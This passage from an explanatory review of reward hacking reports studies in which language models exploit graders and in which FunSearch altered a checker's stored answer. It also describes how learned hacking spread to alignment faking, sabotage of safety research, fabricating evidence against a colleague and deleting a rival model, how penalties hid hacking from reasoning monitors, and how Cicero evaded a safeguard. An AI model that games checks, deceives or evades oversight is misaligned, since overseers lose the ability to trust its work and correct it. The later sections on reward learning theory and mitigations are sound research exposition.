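| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so these rates describe that generation. Every model's rate rose on the harder tasks. A successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls on those tasks, versus 12 on the standard ones, so a shortcut saved more work.

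The two DeepSeek models are the best evidence on the effect of training. They share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited shortcuts more often in all four kinds of task. However, all of their training after pretraining differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to a high rate of exploitation. The Claude 4.5 models had the lowest rates, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training.

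Thaman changed the environment by randomising intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the grading files and restricting access to other files. These changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success stayed at about 83%. The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' standard rates, so it may cover a different mix of runs. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single change and cut exploits by 41.5%.

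Thaman also built chains of up to seven tasks and found that the exploit rate jumped at a length of five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the model can no longer verify its own work, which plausibly explains the jump. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

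Among the models whose reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore miss more than a quarter of exploits. The search for shortcuts was fairly accurate, with 3 false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs. It may miss new kinds of exploit, however.

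### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

Training a model on some exploits can make it use others more often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on some exploits of coding checks and testing them on others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models then used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to exploit coding tasks made a model misbehave much more broadly. They taught a pretrained model about several exploits, through hints in its instructions or synthetic documents, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those exploits worked. The model learned to use the exploits, and in other tests it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, pretended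 to be aligned and tried to sabotage safety research. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

Preventing the hacking reduced the wider misbehaviour, as did safety training on varied situations. A less intuitive remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still hacks, but the hacking does not lead to wider misbehaviour. By contrast, The Decoder reported that strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely.

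The stated reward is the same under both instructions, so it can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that human text associates cheating with other bad conduct. A model that learns to cheat against its instructions may become more likely to act like a dishonest character in general, whereas a model that is allowed to cheat is only following its instructions. The behavioural prior would then determine what else the model learns from the shortcut.

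Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After the model learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs. With inoculation prompting, the scores were about as low as for models that never hacked. They then tried to deliver the message before the model learned to hack, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it scored 0.37 to 0.55, which was worse than without the documents.

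Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents meant to break the link between hacking and misconduct strengthened it instead. When documents linked hacking to particular ethical views, models did adopt those views after they learned to hack. It seems easier to add an association than to override an old one, and a model's answers about hacking are a poor guide to how later training will change it.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models and obtained weaker results. With hints, every model learned to hack in most settings, despite instructions not to. Misbehaviour was less consistent, with an overall rate between 4% and 6.4% in the most misaligned of these runs. The rate reached 12.8% in a model that had learned the exploits from documents, mostly because of one test in which the model acts as a trading assistant and can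 gain influence by fabricating evidence against a colleague. That model fabricated evidence in 65% of attempts. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha's team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

These mixed results strengthen doubts about how realistic the experiments are. The researchers told the models about the exploits and left them open. In Jose and Stastny's environment, every problem had incorrect tests, so no honest solution could earn the reward. Anthropic used real training environments, but outsiders don't know the details of those environments or the rest of Claude's training, so they can't tell why Anthropic found a stronger effect. The tests of misbehaviour are also staged, so a model that frames an imaginary colleague might not frame a real one.

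Golechha and colleagues defend the design by arguing that documents about reward hacking could easily enter a model's pretraining data, and may already have. Hints and documents also save researchers from waiting for a model to find an exploit by chance, which might happen anyway in a much longer training run.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a common safeguard can hide the hacking. When they penalised a model for drifting from its starting point, as Baker and colleagues did in Minecraft, it still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the hack, and they saw more misalignment.

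Models can also cause harm during such training for reasons unrelated to the reward. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ordinary coding problems and background information, such as the news that a rival team's new model threatened the work of one of its developers. The model wrote harmful code, such as a command to delete the rival model, at least once in 74.4% of training runs. To attribute misbehaviour to hacking, researchers therefore need to repeat the training in an environment where the exploits don't work and compare the results. Golechha and colleagues did so, and one of their models drifted slightly towards misalignment even in that environment.

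## How is it decided which behaviour is acceptable?

To call a behaviour a reward hack, an observer has to compare it with the intended objective, which often nobody has written down. The observer can try to infer that objective from what people do, the reward they specified, or how they judge examples. This evidence usually fits more than one objective, so the judgement also depends on what the observer assumed beforehand.

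### One recording, several purposes

Suppose a robot arm learns from a recording of a person gripping a mug and putting it on a shelf. The person may have wanted the mug on the shelf or off the table, or may have wanted to hold it for a while and then lost interest. The recording even fits a reward of zero for everything, because every behaviour is then equally good. If the arm grips the mug and never lets go, whether that is acceptable depends on which of these the person wanted.

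*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R)

Here P(R) is the prior probability of the reward function R, P(D|R) is the probability that someone with that reward would produce the behaviour D, and P(R|D) is the probability of R after observing D. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Someone who wants contact with the mug would grip it and shelve it with probability 0.1, and someone who wants it shelved would do so with probability 0.6. With equal priors, the probability that the person wants the mug shelved is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If the observer starts out 90% sure that the person wants contact, shelving gets a weight of 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06 and contact gets 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, so contact is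 still more likely, at 60%.

| Evidence | Shelving, equal priors | Shelving, 90% prior on contact |
|---|---|---|
| Recording stops at the grip | 50% | 10% |
| One full recording | 86% | 40% |
| Two full recordings | 97% | 80% |

In the first row, both hypotheses are assumed to predict the grip equally well, so the prior alone determines the result, and more recordings that stop at the grip would not change it. Enough full recordings will overcome a bad prior, because each one multiplies the odds in favour of shelving by six.

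To calculate P(D|R), the observer also needs a *behavioural model*, which describes how people with a given reward act. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), where Q is the action's value and T measures how careless they are. Suppose a person who wants the mug shelved is holding it at the shelf. Letting go now is worth 1, and waiting one step is worth 0.99. The probability that the person lets go now is 73% if T is 0.01 but only 52% if T is 0.1, so at the higher T the observer learns little from a delay about what the person wants.

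### Looking for a neutral prior

An observer who knows nothing about the person might try not to favour any hypothesis. A common choice is to assume that the reward for each action in each state is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that this uniform prior over rewards is not always uniform over behaviours.

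For example, suppose a person holding the mug can shelve it, drop it or keep holding it. Shelving or dropping it ends the episode, while holding it leads to the same choice again. The reward for holding arrives at every step, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, holding for ever is worth 100 times that reward. If the reward for holding is positive, which happens half the time, holding almost always beats shelving or dropping, which are each rewarded only once. An observer using the uniform prior therefore assumes, before seeing any behaviour, that there is about a 50% chance the person wants to hold the mug for ever, and only a 25% chance each that they want to shelve it or drop it.

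Lazzati and Metelli's alternative limits how valuable states can be under the best policy and how much worse than the best action any other action can be, rather than the size of each reward. With suitable limits, the three policies they consider are equally likely. But this prior depends on the environment, so policies that are equally likely in one environment may not be in another.

The new prior also captures little of the demonstrator's purpose. If the demonstrator acts optimally, averaging all the rewards that fit gives a reward of 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visited and 0 for any other action there. An agent that maximises this average tries to repeat what it saw. It would grip and shelve the mug where the person did, whatever the person's reasons. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement controls, and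 the resulting policy was still similar to one they had designed to mimic the expert.

### What more data can and cannot settle

When there were only two hypotheses, full recordings soon showed which was correct. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains uncertain about the reward function when any reward function is possible and the data are unlimited. They call a reward *partially identifiable* if the data can narrow it down only to a set of possible rewards.

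An observer can learn from a perfect demonstrator which actions are best, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes, and makes the worse ones less often, provides more information, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. Even then, the observer cannot detect potential-based shaping, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. For the same reason, a designer can add this kind of shaping without changing which actions are best.

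This ambiguity usually does no harm if the agent works in the environment where the observer collected the data. All the rewards that fit the data then have the same best policies, so it does not matter which one the agent maximises. Skalse and colleagues identify an exception when the data are people's rankings of behaviour. Suppose a judge always ranks a shelved mug above a mug left on the table, and both above a broken one. A robot could throw the mug onto the shelf, with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of breaking it. The judge's rankings fit values of 1, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes, which make the throw worth 0.8 on average, so the robot should try it. The same rankings also fit values of 1, 0 and −20, which make the throw worth −1.1, so the robot should leave the mug on the table.

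A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does, provided that mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. If the judge prefers the table to a broken mug 99.9% of the time and the shelf to the table 73% of the time, the difference in value must be larger in the first case. This inference requires knowing exactly how the judge's errors arise and seeing enough repeated judgements to measure their frequency.

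Moving to a new environment is a greater problem. If a mug released on an uneven shelf stays upright half the time and tips over half the time, a reward of 1 for upright and 0 for tipped averages 0.5. A reward of −9 for upright and 10 for tipped also averages 0.5. Releasing the mug is equally attractive under both rewards, so no demonstration on this shelf can distinguish between them. On a level shelf where the mug always stays upright, the first reward gives 1 for releasing it and the second gives −9.

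Skalse and colleagues prove that if the effects of an action change, however slightly, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can assign any value at all to that action. The result requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, and it covers demonstrations but not every kind of data. Asking a judge to compare a clip of an upright mug with a clip of a tipped one would immediately settle whether tipping the mug is acceptable. Collecting demonstrations in several environments can also help.

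All of this assumes that the observer has the right behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose a person puts a mug on a low shelf 5 steps away when a high shelf is 15 steps away. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that the high shelf is worth at most 1.11 times as much to the person as the low one. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.9, the high shelf could be worth up to 2.87 times as much.

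Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard behavioural models, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions can produce a badly wrong reward. On a scale where the greatest possible distance between two rewards is 1, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5. This worst-case result doesn't show how large the errors usually are. They cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models can cause large errors in practice but that more accurate models reduce them.

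Learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't solve the problem. Someone who drops a mug may have wanted to drop it, or may have been trying to put it on a shelf. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner that looks for the simplest combined account of a person's wishes and behaviour will always have bad solutions available, such as concluding that people want exactly what they do, which would make every accident acceptable.

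### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function has also provided evidence about the intended objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should use it as evidence and not as a definition. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that works well there:

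P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β · average intended reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. In one approximation, the agent works out what it would do in training under the stated reward, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. Greater trust in the designer therefore means a larger number of imagined demonstrations.

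One example is a robot that must reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer expects only grass, dirt and the target, but the robot later encounters lava. Training included no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The stated reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, so the agent's beliefs about it stay at the prior.

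The agent still needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, a route across one square of lava takes 6 steps, and a detour takes 10. Crossing the lava might add −20, 0 or 20, with equal probability. The lava adds 0 on average, so an agent that maximises its average return will cross it, for −6 rather than −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing could return −26, so the agent takes the detour.

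A cautious planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward changes the worst case without changing which behaviour scores highest under that reward. Of three reference points compared, the average behaviour in training worked best. With that reference point, the agent falls back on terrain similar to what the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the agent had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. Another version, which tested reward hacking, gave the agent two sensors that always agreed in training. At test time, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. An agent that took the stated reward literally could head for these squares, while the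 cautious agent went to a square that registered as the target on both sensors.

In a harder version, the agent had no indicator for lava. It saw each square as 50 numbers, whose typical values differed between terrains. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, the cautious agent avoided lava almost as well as in the simple versions. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target.

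Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. In the example with the two routes, it would take the detour even if the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold worth 20. They suggest having the agent ask the designer about such squares. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the designer's mistakes are not systematic. If none of the candidate rewards comes close to the intended one, the inference can't find it.

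The method is also less suited to shortcuts that already exist in training. The reward of 0.05 for each step the arm touches the mug produces clutching in the training environment itself. The method assumes that a stated reward usually produces good behaviour there, so an agent that trusted the designer would take clutching as evidence that the designer wanted it. It would treat the circling boat in CoastRunners the same way if the designers had chosen the score with that course in mind. Before using the method, the designer would have to watch the training behaviour and correct the reward.

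### When people judge the behaviour

Designers can also avoid writing a reward by asking people to judge the agent's behaviour. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues regularly showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which clip came closer to the goal. They trained a reward model on the answers and used its predictions as the agent's reward.

Dharna and colleagues describe a task in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people watched from a single camera angle. The agent learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it seemed to be holding the object but had not learned to grasp it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

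This is the same problem as the recording that stops at the grip. When the judges can't see the gap between the hand and the object, their answers fit "the hand is holding the object" and "the hand seems to be holding the object from this angle" equally well, so more comparisons from that camera would not have helped. The depth cues worked because they let the judges tell the two apart, and a second camera might have done the same.

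A reward model can also go wrong on behaviour that nobody has judged. Suppose that in every clip people preferred, the hand was closed around the object and partly hid it from view. A network could fit these judgements by rewarding either a closed grip or a hidden object, and its inductive bias would determine which it learned. If it learned to reward hidden objects, the agent could collect that reward by hiding the object without gripping it, which nobody had approved. Skalse and colleagues note that if an agent reaches very different states from those in the data, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. They make this point theoretically, about reward learning of any kind, and don't say which features a neural network will learn to reward.

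Training an agent on a reward model makes the model's errors more important, because the agent learns to do whatever the model rates highly. People can judge new behaviours as they appear, but only if they notice and understand them.

People may also disagree about which behaviour is acceptable. Dharna and colleagues argue that choosing whose preferences count is not a purely technical question and that the public should have a say. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Koster and colleagues used data on people's behaviour and preferences to train agents to propose rules for a group, then had people vote on the results.

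### A hack or a creative solution?

In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a position where players learn to use only the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the AlphaGo team, recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. In the team's London office, Marc Lanctot and his colleagues spent an hour or two trying to work out what the program was doing. AlphaGo won the game, and people now play such moves.

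The boat that circled in CoastRunners also ignored convention and scored well, yet people call its behaviour a hack. A third case falls between the two. Researchers trained a controller to keep plasma stable in a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it used coils intended for another purpose and put heavy strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again.

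| Test | Move 37 | Circling boat | Tokamak coils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it surprise people? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the environment allow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it score well on the stated reward? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it achieve the main purpose? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did people accept it once they understood it? | Yes | No | No |

The first three tests can't separate a hack from a discovery. Asking about the main purpose distinguishes Move 37 from the circling boat. AlphaGo's goal was to win, which was what its designers wanted, so an unusual way of winning was welcome. But the answer depends on what the purpose includes. The tokamak controller passes if the purpose was to keep the plasma stable, and fails if it was to do so without damaging the reactor. A robot that slides along on its hips has succeeded if the aim was to move forward, but not if it was to walk.

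Asking whether people accept the behaviour takes such unwritten limits into account, but people can judge too early. If spectators could have vetoed Move 37 when it was played, they might have rejected it as an error. People may also disagree. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the tokamak project, enjoyed seeing reinforcement learning exploit everything it could, while the physicists worried about their reactor.

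An independent check can help when a result looks too good to be true. In 2014, Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments from standard laboratory components. He gave it two crystals that each produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states, and expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. The program found a design with 10. This could have been a bug in the simulator, like the vanishing fireballs in the predicted version of Doom. After several days of discussion, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, in which nobody can tell which crystal the photons came from. But a check of this kind only establishes that the result is real. It would not settle whether the tokamak controller's strategy was acceptable, because that strategy also worked in a real reactor.

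The same search can produce discoveries and hacks. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write programs for the cap set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. FunSearch made the biggest improvement in 20 years on how large such a set is known to be in high dimensions. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had also found where the checking program kept the correct answer in memory and changed that answer to make the task easier. Discoveries and hacks are easy to tell apart in this case, because anyone can check whether any three of the points lie on a line, however the program found them.

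The line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is harder to draw in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Meta's agent Cicero had a safeguard that kept its messages consistent with its plans. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, it often sent no message, and afterwards it sometimes apologised for having missed the ally's message. An opponent might consider this good play, but someone who wanted an honest agent would not. Dharna and colleagues present this behaviour first as a strategic innovation and later as a warning about agents that get around oversight.

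## Can reward hacking be ruled out, and what reduces it?

Suppose a designer has decided which behaviour is acceptable and could, in principle, give every policy a score, the intended reward, on that basis. The agent trains on a simpler stated reward, and it is almost always possible for the stated reward to rise while the intended one falls. Practical remedies therefore keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust, or use further knowledge of what can go wrong.

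### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the two expected returns, the pair is hackable when the available policies include two, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

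In their example, a robot chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so the intended reward is 1 for each clean room. The designer might simplify this by rewarding only some of the rooms:

| Rooms cleaned | Intended reward | Stated reward: attic and bedroom | Stated reward: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
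| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If only the attic earns reward, a robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the stated reward by 1 but lowers the owner's reward by 1, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the attic and bedroom both earn reward, the same switch leaves the stated reward at 1. No other switch causes a conflict either, because any switch that raises the stated reward raises it by at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen lowers the owner's reward by at most 1.

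Whether a reward can safely ignore differences in value can also depend on their size. Suppose the stated reward is 1 for each clean room, but the owner values a clean attic at 1, a bedroom at 1.5 and a kitchen at 2. This pair of rewards is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the owner prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, while the stated reward is 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the other two rooms.

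### Why almost every pair is hackable

The safe pairs in this example are safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose the stated reward counts only the attic and bedroom, and the robot cleans each room with probability 50%. If it raises the attic's probability to 60% and lowers the kitchen's to 30%, the average stated reward rises from 1.0 to 1.1, but the average intended reward falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

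Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if it is trivial or equivalent. In a trivial pair, at least one reward gives every policy the same return, so an agent can learn nothing from it. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order. Potential-based shaping produces an equivalent reward, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

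The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. The reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point. For each reward, the return rises fastest in one direction, which is the same at every point. If two rewards have different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other. The points for all random policies fill a solid region, so the agent has room for a small step like this from any point inside it. Policies that never act at random are separate points, and there may be no move between them that raises one return and lowers the other.

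The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, because these also fill a solid region. The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random in a finite environment. As long as the policies in the set don't all behave alike, every intended reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the intended reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before their ranking reverses. But this requires knowing how the intended reward ranks the policies. Most learning algorithms also act at random while they explore, so the result for policies that never do so doesn't cover them.

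The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for washing dishes gives a low score to a robot that leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change. This makes the reward hackable, although a robot is unlikely to discover that policy and then abandon it to wash dishes. So a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues count hacking in five of the nine cases in which Pan and colleagues tested flawed rewards.

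### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

An unhackable reward is much easier to find if the set of policies is small enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is unhackable over just two policies, the best policy for that reward and a reference policy. This means that an agent that fully optimises the corrected reward won't do worse than the reference policy.

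Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking using the same comparison in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that designers choose a stated reward because it fits the behaviour they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. A stated reward therefore counts as a reasonable proxy if its correlation r with the intended reward is positive across the states and actions produced by a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy yields less intended reward than the reference policy does.

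In the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues also used, the agent raised the average speed by blocking a side road. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so the correlation in ordinary traffic isn't evidence of what happens when someone does.

This suggests keeping the agent close to the reference policy, and a short derivation shows how close. Let I and S be the intended and stated rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy. Then

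S = rI + √(1 − r²) · E

where E is the part of the stated reward that has no correlation with the intended one. Under the reference policy, E averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A new policy can have different averages, but they obey the same equation, so

average I = [average S − √(1 − r²) · average E] / r

The designer can observe the average of S but doesn't know how much of its increase comes from E. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of E to √χ², where the *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's:

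χ² = average under the new policy of [new frequency / reference frequency − 1]

Substituting this limit gives Laidlaw and colleagues' main result:

gain in intended reward ≥ [gain in stated reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the stated reward by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the intended reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula allows a fall of up to 0.375 standard deviations. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

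### Does staying close work?

The resulting training objective is the stated return minus λ√χ², where λ should be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the stated reward. A better proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, as Baker and colleagues did in Minecraft, but it usually limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss reward hacking. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the agent's actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the agent reaches would increase as this happened. The chi-squared divergence is also more sensitive than the KL divergence to rare behaviour. If a state becomes 1,000 times as frequent, the KL divergence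 weights it by the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence weights it by about 1,000.

They tested several versions of the penalty on five tasks. The pandemic agent's stated reward left out the political cost of some decisions, and the diabetes agent's gave priority to saving money on insulin. In the chatbot task, a small reward model provided the stated reward and a larger one stood in for the intended reward. A tomato-watering robot got extra stated reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes seemed to be watered. These are the median intended rewards from five training runs (higher is better):

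| Task | Reference policy | Stated reward only | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

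Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference policy, but all of them did better than it with the chi-squared penalty on visits. In the chatbot task, a whole response counts as one action, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits.

However, the agent can't move far from the reference policy, even when it should. The chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and the agent trained on the intended reward in the diabetes task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The method also must train an extra network to estimate how the agent's visits differ from the reference policy's.

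The table is somewhat optimistic because it shows results for each penalty at its best λ, judged by the intended reward. A designer who could measure the intended reward that well might not need a proxy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that the chi-squared penalty on visits worked over a wider range of λ than penalties on actions. To calculate λ from the formula, a designer needs r, which requires scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour on the intended objective. Even without a value for r, the designer has to know that the reference behaviour is acceptable and that the stated reward is a good guide to it.

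### Penalising known shortcuts

A designer who can list the shortcuts may find it simpler to penalise or forbid them. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this with a robot in a 5 × 5 grid containing four squares of dirt and a bin. The robot could vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The stated reward came from a sensor that counted the squares without visible dirt, and the intended reward counted deliveries to the bin.

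Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered or covered, or is still in the robot when the episode ends. Therefore

rise in sensor reading = deliveries + covers + dirt still carried at the end

Osei defines a cost equal to the last two terms. If a rule keeps this cost at or below K, the robot's deliveries are at least the rise in the sensor reading minus K. For example, the program could block the cover action after K − 1 uses, which allows for the one unit of dirt the robot may still be carrying at the end. The guarantee holds in every episode, but a robot that does nothing also satisfies it, because it makes no deliveries and the reading does not rise.

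Osei proved this guarantee but did not train an agent with the hard limit. Instead, the trained robot paid a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost. Covering dirt then earned 1 from the sensor and lost 2. The robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, because random exploration finds the rug far more easily than the whole sequence of steps to the bin. The results of the final test runs were:

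| Outcome | Sensor reward only | With penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in sensor reading | 2 | 3 |
| Dirt delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Dirt covered | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt still carried at the end | 0 | 1 |

The penalty and demonstrations eliminated covering, but the robot delivered only two of the four units of dirt. Osei writes that the final policy also delivered all the dirt it picked up, which contradicts the reported cost of 1. The experiment used a single layout and can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the demonstrations. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero.

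A more basic limit is that a designer who can write down this cost already knows enough to write down the intended reward, since by the equation the sensor reward minus the cost is exactly the number of deliveries. For a larger task, the designer would have to know every way the stated reward could rise without progress on the objective. If the robot could also block the sensor, for example, the equation and the guarantee would no longer hold.

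### Discounting doubtful rewards

Instead of listing the shortcuts, a designer could look for signs that the reward is unreliable. *Inverse reward design* does this by treating the stated reward as evidence and planning for the worst case. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses a simpler rule. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and also receives rewards from several annotators. It then ranks actions by

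score = average value / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the value estimates, σₕ is that of the annotators' rewards, and λ, α and β are weights. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 20 with standard deviations of 1 and 3 has a score of 20/11, or 1.8. An action worth 10 with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0 has a score of 6.7, so the agent prefers it.

The rule works as intended only if the values are positive. An action worth −20 with the same disagreement as the first action scores −1.8, so disagreement raises the score of a harmful action.

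Singha tested the method in grids with a goal worth 10 and traps worth 4 that counted against the agent on the intended reward. In a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 with a standard method to 274, a reduction of 93.6%. Another of Singha's tables lists 141 and 10 visits for the same size of grid, so the percentage is easier to interpret than the counts. In a separate comparison of versions, most of the reduction came from using disagreement to rank actions. The standard agent visited traps 16.2 times, and an agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but ignored them when ranking actions still visited 13.5 times. Discounting for disagreement among the value estimates alone reduced this to 4, and discounting for both kinds brought it close to zero.

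However, avoiding traps did not make the agent good at the task. Its intended return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, which is still negative.

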